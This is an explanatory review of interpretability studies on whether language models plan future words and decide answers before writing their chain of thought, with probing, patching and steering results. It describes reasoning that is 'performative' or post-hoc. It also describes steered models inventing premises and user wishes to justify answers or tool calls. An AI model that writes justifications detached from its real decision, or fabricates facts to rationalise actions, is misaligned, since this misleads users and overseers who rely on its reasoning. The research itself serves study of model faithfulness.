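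This is strong evidence that Haiku can write towards a word represented at the line break, but weaker evidence of how often Haiku chooses one there by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the imitation network may have lacked the right features. The researchers also call their published examples a biased sample, because their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

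### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions for a latent plan on the rabbit result. A state inside the model must cause a later word, which they call forward planning, and it must shape the text leading up to that word, which they call backward planning.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows the purpose of the second condition. A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation hasn't shaped the text in between.

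Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" before "accountant". They wrote 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which required "an", and gave them to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with a completed example so that the model would continue with an article.

Every model got "a" right more than 80% of the time, which is easy because "a" is much more common. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" improved with size in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

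The small models may have made these mistakes even though they could find the coming word. In another test, a number of animals leave and the model has to continue with "there is" or "there are". Small models could work out how many were left, but didn't use that number to choose the verb before it, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Models with at least 8 billion parameters made no mistakes on this test. On a Spanish version with "el" and "la", even the larger models chose "la" in no more than 60% of the cases that needed it.

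Inside the largest model, features for accounting were active at the word "is", before the article. They activated features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an". To check that this chain mattered, the researchers made two changes:

- On questions a model had got right, they set the planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell when it was "an".
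- On questions a model had got wrong, they multiplied the planning features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct.

Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", presumably because a model writes "a" by default and needs a plan only to write a different one. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't improve performance.

Two other explanations could account for this result without planning. The accounting features might directly raise the score for "an", with no reasoning back from the noun. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted those features while freezing all the model's other features. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as good. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is hard to rule out for articles, but it is unlikely for "is 1 dog", where the planning features worked in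 much the same way.

So these models do plan, but only one word ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets, the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time. It mostly did so without a plan like Haiku's, and when it began the second line, there was little sign of how that line would end. Near the end of the line, features that track the approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The model then retrieved the sound it had to match, such as "-ayed", and chose a word like "laid".

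To test for backward planning, the researchers steered the models by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different sound. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so those features influenced the later word. The words leading up to it changed too, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme fit better. The researchers checked this by removing the last word and having a model fill it in. With steering on, the model was about as likely to supply the new rhyme after its original line as after the line it had written under steering. With steering off, it completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

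The larger models sometimes planned a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before a model wrote "in the night", though features like this appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When the researchers boosted such features while a model was continuing a children's story, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

### Readable in many models, used in one

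Ma and Rui looked for plans at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they first trained probes on ordinary text to predict which token a model would write at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

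In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes in ordinary text predicted the word eight tokens ahead. Models therefore don't carry information about distant words at every point in a text. Part of this gap arises because rhyming words are easier to guess, since only a few words will complete a rhyme, whereas almost anything could appear eight tokens into an ordinary passage.

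Comparing the line break with the next token is more telling. If rhyme information only accumulated as the model read, it should be about as readable one token later. In the largest model of each family, it was clearly more readable at the line break. The gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest, but it was indistinguishable from zero in Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters.

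Even a large gap doesn't show that the model uses the information. Attention may just gather facts about the preceding line at the line break. To find out, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One patched line did, ending with "someone would appear".

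They did this at the last word of the first line and, separately, at the line break. These are the shares of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which patching the line break redirected the rhyme more than 7% of the time. Patching its 62 layers one at a time showed that the information moved from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the last word was highly effective and patching the line break did almost nothing, but this reversed around layer 30. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines switched rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there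 were only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Steering, which used many more prompts, showed the same shift.

Each layer has many attention "heads", which can each gather information from different earlier positions. Ma and Rui ranked Gemma's heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyming word. Patching only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected the rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter version, which changed only the information these heads had taken from the rhyming word, redirected it 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching random sets of heads never redirected the rhyme.

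Gemma-3-27B therefore moves information about the rhyme to the line break and uses it from there, as Haiku seems to. This meets the forward condition. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their experiment does not show whether the model also chooses the preceding words to lead up to it. The other models can still rhyme by drawing on the first line when they reach the rhyme word, as the smaller Qwen models did.

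### Why the verdicts differ

*What's the plan?* covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and argues that implicit planning is universal among them. This is a much more positive conclusion than Ma and Rui's, though the measurements mostly agree with theirs. It steered models from one rhyme to another using the average difference in activations between lines with each ending. Steering at the last word of the first line worked across the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

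Much of the disagreement is about what steering at the last word proves. The paper takes it as evidence that the model represents the planned rhyme there. But the last word also sets the sound to be matched, so changing the activation there is a lot like changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt. A model that didn't choose a rhyme until it had to write one would respond in the same way.

The paper offers better evidence from a test of whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. The researchers took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word, and asked the model to complete it without the first line. If the model had been leading up to a particular rhyme, the remaining words should still suggest it. In every model, they did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering suggested the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines suggested theirs. In one example,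 steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain", and most readers would expect "rain" after "sun and" even without the rest of the poem.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning because they used a harder test. They kept the first line, so the model could get a rhyme from it whatever the second line said. In their main comparison they also kept steering towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small benefit from better-fitting words. Removing the first line makes such a benefit easier to detect, but it can't show how early the preparation began, since two words of build-up may be enough. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the steering effect usually mattered only towards the end of the line. That looks more like the short phrases Hanna and Ameisen found than a plan for the whole line.

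Subject matter could also explain part of the result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, so the second may be too, and "light" becomes a likely ending even if the model never planned it. Steering may carry over some subject matter along with the sound, because it uses averages over whole lines.

*What's the plan?* also tested articles, using pairs of answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed the answer and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, in which a model had to choose the right article without help. A direction based on questions with "an" answers may also encode the article itself.

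*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test and found less evidence of planning. The test required a feature that promotes a specific later word. Suppressing that feature had to change the next token, change the text in between and remove the later word. Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed. Features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion (from "had to grab") seemed to combine only when the model reached "habit". The test can miss a plan for a rhyming sound that isn't tied to a particular word, which is the kind of plan the steering experiments look for.

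The same small model did pass in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which code calls item 1 because it counts from 0. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" it would need later in the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the rule. On other tasks it improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

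These results are evidence that many models plan a word or a short phrase ahead. The evidence that a model chooses a word when it starts a line and writes the whole line towards it comes mainly from Haiku. The similar change from "rabbit" to "mouse" in Claude Opus 4.6 adds some support.

### Preparation or by-product?

A state can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions even if training never rewarded the model for preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues call such states "breadcrumbs", in contrast to pre-caching. The model computes them only because they help with the next token, but they are also useful later.

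Wu and colleagues showed that training can produce pre-caching by designing a task that needs it. A small transformer reads random numbers x(1), x(2) and so on, and at each position n it must output

y(n) = z(n) [sin(10x(n − 1)) + … + sin(10x(n − 10))] + (1 − z(n)) x(n)

Here z(n) is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is 1, the model has to compute the sum of ten sines, which is hard for a two-layer network to do all at once. The task is much easier if the network computes sin(10x) for each number as it arrives, although that value is useless for the output at that position. The trained model did this, even when z(n) was 1 only 1% of the time. Myopic training, which removes the reward for preparing, mostly failed.

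On ordinary English, by contrast, a GPT-2-sized model did almost as well after myopic training, which gives it no incentive to prepare anything for later. Its prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.40, compared with 3.28 after normal training and 5.33 for a model that could use only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap when they trained tiny models on children's stories, with an error of 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training. Grammatical information was about equally readable in both kinds of model, so preparation seems to help with something other than basic grammar. The benefit of preparing evidently depends on the text and the training set-up as well as the model's size.

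They also looked in Gemma 2 2B for features that affect later tokens much more than the next one. If models predict far ahead by pre-caching, these features should be especially useful for reading upcoming tokens from an activation. They were less useful than other features at every distance tested, up to five tokens ahead. So in ordinary text, being able to read a word early is mostly a sign of breadcrumbs. The features with unusually large effects on later tokens often concerned code or other formal text. This fits with Nainani and colleagues, who found plans in code in a model of the same size and family.

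The "accountant" result is not evidence against the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Representing "accountant" early helps the model predict the next word, "an", so next-token training would reward it directly. The representation can be both a plan and a breadcrumb, because Hanna and Ameisen ask what a state does in the finished model, while Wu and colleagues ask why training produced it.

"Rabbit" is harder to explain as a by-product. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed it, Haiku's new line still began "His hunger was" and changed only from the fourth word on. The features at the line break therefore seem to have mattered more for later words than for the next one. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B also suggest this, since they carry a rhyme to a position where the model is about to write the start of a line. Neither result is conclusive, because a state can also affect the probability of the next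 word without changing which word the model picks. Myopic training would be a more direct test, but Wu and colleagues applied it only to models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Gemma-3-27B.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning might be slow to develop. During pre-training, wrongly predicting "a" before "accountant" has little effect on later predictions, because the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from that. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more. Results from the open models give this some indirect support. In *What's the plan?*, versions trained further to follow instructions generally scored higher on planning than the originals. Nainani and colleagues found that the original Gemma-2-2B matched the instruction-trained version on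 code that needed only improvisation, but did worse on code that required planning.

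## Do models decide before they write out their reasoning?

Most of the plans that researchers have found in language models reach only a few words ahead. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, so a model that settled on an answer before writing any of it would have to hold that answer for much longer. If a model does decide first, which researchers call pre-commitment, the reasoning it then writes may be a justification, like the reasons people invent for choices they made on other grounds.

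Experiments have found good evidence both for and against models choosing an answer before they write out their reasoning. Much of the difference in results seems to depend on whether the model could have answered without reasoning.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. The others asked whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A probe read the activation just before the reasoning and predicted the answer that the model would give after it. The accuracies below are averages over the five models, and the last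 column gives the range of probe scores:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 86% | 86% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sport | 72% | 82% | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The probe was almost perfect on tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy. It was weakest on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while reasoning.

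The pattern is only rough. Reasoning helped about as much with sport, where the probe did well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning about logic (from 65% to 90%), yet its logic answers were also the easiest for the probe to predict. Some of the probe's low scores may just reflect weak models. Gemma 2 2B got 62% of the logic questions right with or without reasoning, and if its answers were partly random, no probe could have predicted them well.

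The researchers also took questions that the models had answered correctly, replaced the reasoning with three dots, and had the models answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. The models may have settled on the unchanged answers before reasoning, but they could also have worked them out after reading the dots. That may be what happened with logical deduction, where at least 80% of the answers stayed the same although they were hard to predict with probes in advance.

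An early answer can also change. Before the models wrote out their reasoning, the probe could read their answers about anachronisms almost perfectly. But the models changed 52% to 78% of these answers when the researchers inserted reasoning that implied the opposite answer without stating it.

### Pushing a model towards the other answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the researchers steered models along it towards the wrong answer on questions the models had answered correctly. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than equally strong pushes in random directions. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes had less effect on them.

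The reasoning that led to the flipped answers often had one of two faults. Sometimes the model invented a premise. One model, steered towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, then concluded that it was the newest.

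The second fault suggests that some of the steering's influence bypassed the written reasoning. If the steering had changed the answer only by changing the reasoning, the reasoning should have supported the new answer. But the steering was also applied while the model wrote its answer, so it may simply have made "yes" or "no" more likely at that point. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer as a better test.

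Strong steering also damaged the reasoning in general. Another language model checked a random sample of 200 flipped responses for two faults: invented premises and conclusions that didn't follow. It found both faults in 108 responses, only the first in 47 and only the second in 40. One of the responses with both faults used the non-existent word "choyevness".

### How an answer develops during the reasoning

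Reasoning models write much more than the short explanations in those experiments, which gives researchers more places to look for the answer. Boppana and colleagues tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B through their reasoning. They used an attention probe, forced answering and a "text reader", a second language model that saw only the text. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

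On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarise this contrast by comparing how fast the methods improve. They measure accuracy at intervals of 5% of the reasoning, fit a smooth curve for each method and compute

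performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of text-reader accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole of the reasoning, and the text reader's rises from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so the measure is 0.4. They also calculated it with forced answering in place of the probe:

| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answering against text reader |
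|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near 0 means that the answer becomes readable in the text and inside the model at about the same rate. The probe can still detect the answer before the text reveals it, because two curves that stay the same distance apart also give 0. The contrast between the two sets of questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

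On an MMLU-Redux question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". Their explanation is that training mainly rewards these models for correct answers, so they have little incentive to be brief or to reveal an answer early.

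Reasoning models also write apparent changes of mind, such as going back on an earlier step or suddenly realising something. To see whether these reflect real uncertainty, the researchers picked out the 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Apparent changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest, so they are a sign of uncertainty, but not a very reliable one.

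Their timing is even less clear. DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider its answer on MMLU-Redux shortly after the probe's reading shifted, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change before the probe's reading did. These patterns depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they allowed between the two events. In some cases, the two clearly changed together. On a question about Python 3, the probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2 until step 38, when the reasoning turned to the difference between the versions. The written answer and the probe's reading both changed then.

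If a probe can read the answer early, a developer could save money by stopping the model there. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 80% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved about 40% of the tokens (the paper's abstract gives 30%).

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answering after every sentence of the reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But this average covers very different tasks. Across six set-ups of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, these are the shares of cases in which the answer never changed, not even from the one the model gave with no reasoning:

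| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87% to 99% |
| Writing a search query | 54% to 88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50% to 68% |
| Maths problems, mostly with numerical answers | 8% to 31% |

The paper's title overstates these results. Only someone who has seen the whole response can tell which change was the last. A check that finds nothing wrong leaves the answer the same, but it could have caught a mistake, and some of the later reasoning did seem to catch mistakes. Using a probe to stop Qwen3-4B early lowered accuracy by less than 2% when it saved 500 tokens per question, but by about 4% when it saved 1,000 on the maths problems.

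### Choosing whether to act

Unlike the correctness of a factual answer, using a tool is something the model decides. Esakkiraja and colleagues gave requests and a list of available tools to two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations.

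The score then fell to a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probe read the same choice at the start and at the end more than 80% of the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty at first. The dip could also come from the probe, which reads one token at a time. The choice might still be readable at the end of the prompt even if the activation at a token early in the reasoning doesn't repeat it.

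Steering changed many of these choices. At the strongest setting, with 100 test cases for each figure, these are the shares that flipped:

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

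In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards using a tool, it again noted that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then reasoned that the user might want to use the tool to play the song, and set the volume to 100. Such justifications were common when steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on the When2Call benchmark. Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals and agreed about 58 of these cases. In 53 of the 58, they judged that Qwen3-4B had mainly invented facts or user wishes to justify the call.

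Steering the model away from calling a tool tended to make it hesitate. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally called a search tool after five sentences of reasoning. Under steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, mostly about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and then asked the user for more information.

These flips show that the direction influences the choice. But the steering continued throughout the response, so they don't show that the model had made the choice before reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-4B changed its choice in 18% to 29% of cases, compared with 26% to 62% with reasoning at the same steering strength. If the model had already made its choice, reasoning shouldn't have made that choice easier to flip. Flips were probably more common with reasoning because the longer response gave the steering more chances to take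 effect.

The prompt alone might also predict the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and in many of their examples the right choice follows from something obvious in the prompt, such as whether any tool fits the request. The BFCL test makes this problem worse because its two halves come from different collections, one in which the tools never match the request and one in which they easily solve it. The probe may have detected that no tool fits, which is a reason for the decision rather than the decision itself. This distinction may matter little for such easy choices, because a model that has detected that no tool fits has almost nothing left to decide.

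*Why2Speak* does include a text-only baseline, and its results are very different. Its model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak now or stay silent. A probe for the decision, applied before the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for the baseline, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision directly. In that version, a probe at the same position scored 0.997, against 0.621 for the text-only baseline.

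The second probe's task was easier, because the direct version's decision was the next word the model would write. But its success shows that a probe at this position can find a decision when there is one, so the failure to find one in the reasoning version is good evidence that the model hadn't yet decided.

Qwen3-8B's activations did contain information about the situation before the model began reasoning. Each conversation had one of five kinds of gap that an assistant could fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. A probe identified the right kind 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% after it, compared with 20% for guessing. The model seems to represent the situation first and settle on a response later. The early tool-choice signal could also be information about the situation, which usually determines the choice of tool.

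This result comes from 196 shortened examples. On full conversations, the probe predicted the decision somewhat better than the text alone did, even before the reasoning, although the decision was still far easier to detect afterwards.

*Why2Speak* also suggests that interrupting a model's reasoning to see what it would answer can itself change the answer. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B spoke up in 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones, so the written reasoning had a modest effect.

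### Answers that only the reasoning produces

Some answers don't seem to exist anywhere in the model until it has worked through the steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 school maths problems, stopping them after each step to ask for the answer. These are the shares they got right:

| Stopped after | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
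|---|---|---|
| No steps | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| The full solution | 56% | 49% |

When forced to answer after the first step, the models gave the right answer on only about 4% of the problems they eventually solved. Forcing an answer tends to overstate how early it is available, so scores this close to zero are strong evidence that the models didn't have the answers yet.

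The same paper explains why experiments on finished reasoning can give the opposite impression. Garcia showed models a correct solution whose last line stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong answer every time, and the 3-billion-parameter version did so 63% of the time, but the 32-billion-parameter version did so only 1% of the time. The two smaller models need the steps to find an answer of their own, but ignore them when a finished solution already states one. Their results alone could therefore give the false impression that they don't use the steps to reach an answer.

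Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked inside models for early answers on 12 tasks. Their reader works like the tuned lens, but its translation step is a small network with a bottleneck:

scores = W · B g(Ax)

Here A compresses the activation x to 256 numbers, g is a simple nonlinear function, and B expands the result. W is the model's own scoring step. The researchers trained the reader to predict the final answer from any token in the reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model reasons briefly and decisively, so it should be more likely than most to show a plan if it has one.

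In one task, called Parity, the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. While the smaller model was counting, the reader's estimate of the final answer stayed around 50%, no better than a guess. The estimate exceeded 90% only after the model had counted the last digit. In another task, the model is given a list of connections between points and must determine whether a path leads from one point to another. The reader found the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

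Parity is an extreme case because a single extra digit reverses the answer, so a partial count doesn't help. Although a network could in principle count the digits in the prompt before it writes anything, these models do little better than chance on Parity when they can't reason in writing, so they probably hadn't reached an answer before they began to write.

On easier tasks, Xu and colleagues could partly predict the answer from the start of the reasoning. They describe this early signal as a rough "gist" from pattern matching, and found that it became stable only near the end. They may be underestimating the signal because they predict the answer from one token at a time, a method that didn't work for Boppana and colleagues on long reasoning. This limitation wouldn't explain the results on Parity, though, because the model can't solve that task without written steps.

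### What separates the cases

How difficult a task is for the particular model explains much of the difference. The small models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* identified anachronisms about as well without reasoning as with it, and their answers could be decoded before they began reasoning. Garcia's models could solve almost none of their maths problems without reasoning, and their answers could be decoded only as they reasoned.

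Larger models can answer more questions directly, so probes should be able to detect their answers earlier in the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found this when they compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with smaller models trained on its outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) started with near-chance accuracy and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost at once. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, so the trend isn't smooth. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large one can answer from recall, so reasoning that was necessary in one generation of models may be unnecessary in the next.

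Even when a model needs to reason to find the answer, it often keeps writing long after finding it. Datta and colleagues also tested much harder questions, including GPQA-Diamond and problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The models changed their answers more often on these, but still wrote about 32% to 67% of their reasoning after the last change.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' written reasoning and internal state tended to agree less on tasks where reasoning helped more, whereas the other studies suggest that they should agree most there. The researchers tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning questions. At each step, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked separately whether the text had already stated it. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps.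 In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal barely moved while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

There are two reasons to give this result less weight. The method tracks the correct answer instead of the one the model will give, so it can miss a model that settles early on a wrong answer. The scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain. On the MMLU-Pro questions, agreement was 0.90 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.19 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.90 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The middle model seems unlikely to decide so differently from the other two, and a quirk in how it writes its answers could produce such a drop.

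The effect of training is less certain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* repeated its experiments on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe did well on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it did considerably worse than in the other models. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on the reasoning it writes. But GPT-OSS 20B also has an unusual design in which each token uses only part of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. When they steered two other reasoning models, the models often changed their choices.

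Li and colleagues make a more direct comparison, between Qwen 2.5 models and versions of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Agreement between the text and the internal signal was about the same for both at 7 billion parameters (0.72), slightly higher for the reasoning versions at 14 billion (0.56 against 0.50) and lower for them at 32 billion (0.56 against 0.66). The reasoning training showed no consistent effect on agreement, though the measure may be too erratic to detect one.

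How early a model decides also depends on the type of choice. In the experiments by Datta and colleagues, models hardly ever changed their choice of tool, but usually changed their numerical answers at least once. A model can often choose a tool by matching the request to a description, whereas it has to calculate a number. But having few options doesn't guarantee an early decision. In *Why2Speak*, the model had only two options, speaking or staying silent, and its choice was still unreadable three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The conversation gave only weak clues to what the model would do, and the model had to judge whether a remark would help.

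## When does a readable answer count as a decision?

Much of the evidence that models decide early comes from probes that predict a model's choice from its activations. A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't decided anything. The probe may have learned to do the task itself, or the prompt may reveal the answer. The model may carry the information without using it, or may just be about to write the word the probe predicts. Each of these explanations can be checked with a different test.

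### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned labels that the researchers had just made up, so a probe can succeed at this "control task" only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

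| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was slightly more accurate, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer simple probes.

Memorising works here because the same words appear in the training and test sentences, but it helps much less when every test case is a new question. Han and colleagues trained probes of different sizes to predict a model's final answers to puzzles before it had written any reasoning. As the probes got larger, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 16% and 19%, about the same as guessing. A control task for a probe for decisions should target whatever recurs between cases, such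 as the position in the response.

### Answers that the prompt gives away

A model computes its activations from the prompt, so anything a probe finds in them before the model starts writing could in principle also be worked out from the prompt itself. A text-only baseline tests whether simple features of the prompt are enough to do this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version, which turns each prompt into a list of word counts, gives more weight to rare words, and trains the same kind of classifier on these lists as on the activations.

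*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal state only if it beats both a classifier like this and the strategy of always guessing the most common answer. It reports

added information = best probe accuracy − best baseline accuracy

Always guessing the most common answer can be very accurate. In the conversations that *Why2Speak* uses, the assistant should speak at only about 13% of the possible moments, so always predicting silence would be right about 87% of the time.

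Word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore word order and so can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A second language model that reads the prompt is a harder baseline to beat, but it can be too hard, because a good enough model will work out the answer independently, even though the first model may have already decided on it. Cases where the first model answers wrongly are therefore especially useful. A probe that has found the first model's choice should predict the mistake, while a second model that solves the problem will tend to predict the right answer.

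### Information that the model doesn't use

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it. *Amnesic Probing* does this by training a linear probe for a property, deleting the direction the probe relies on, and repeating this with new probes until none does better than guessing the most common label. Deleting a direction w from an activation x gives

x′ = x − [(x · w) / |w|²] w

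In the earlier two-number example, where x was (1.5, 0.5) and w was (2, 0), this leaves (0, 0.5). The probe can no longer read anything from the activation, but the second number is unchanged.

The paper applied this to BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides. Any deletion might do damage, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. These are the results for two properties when BERT could see the word it had to predict:

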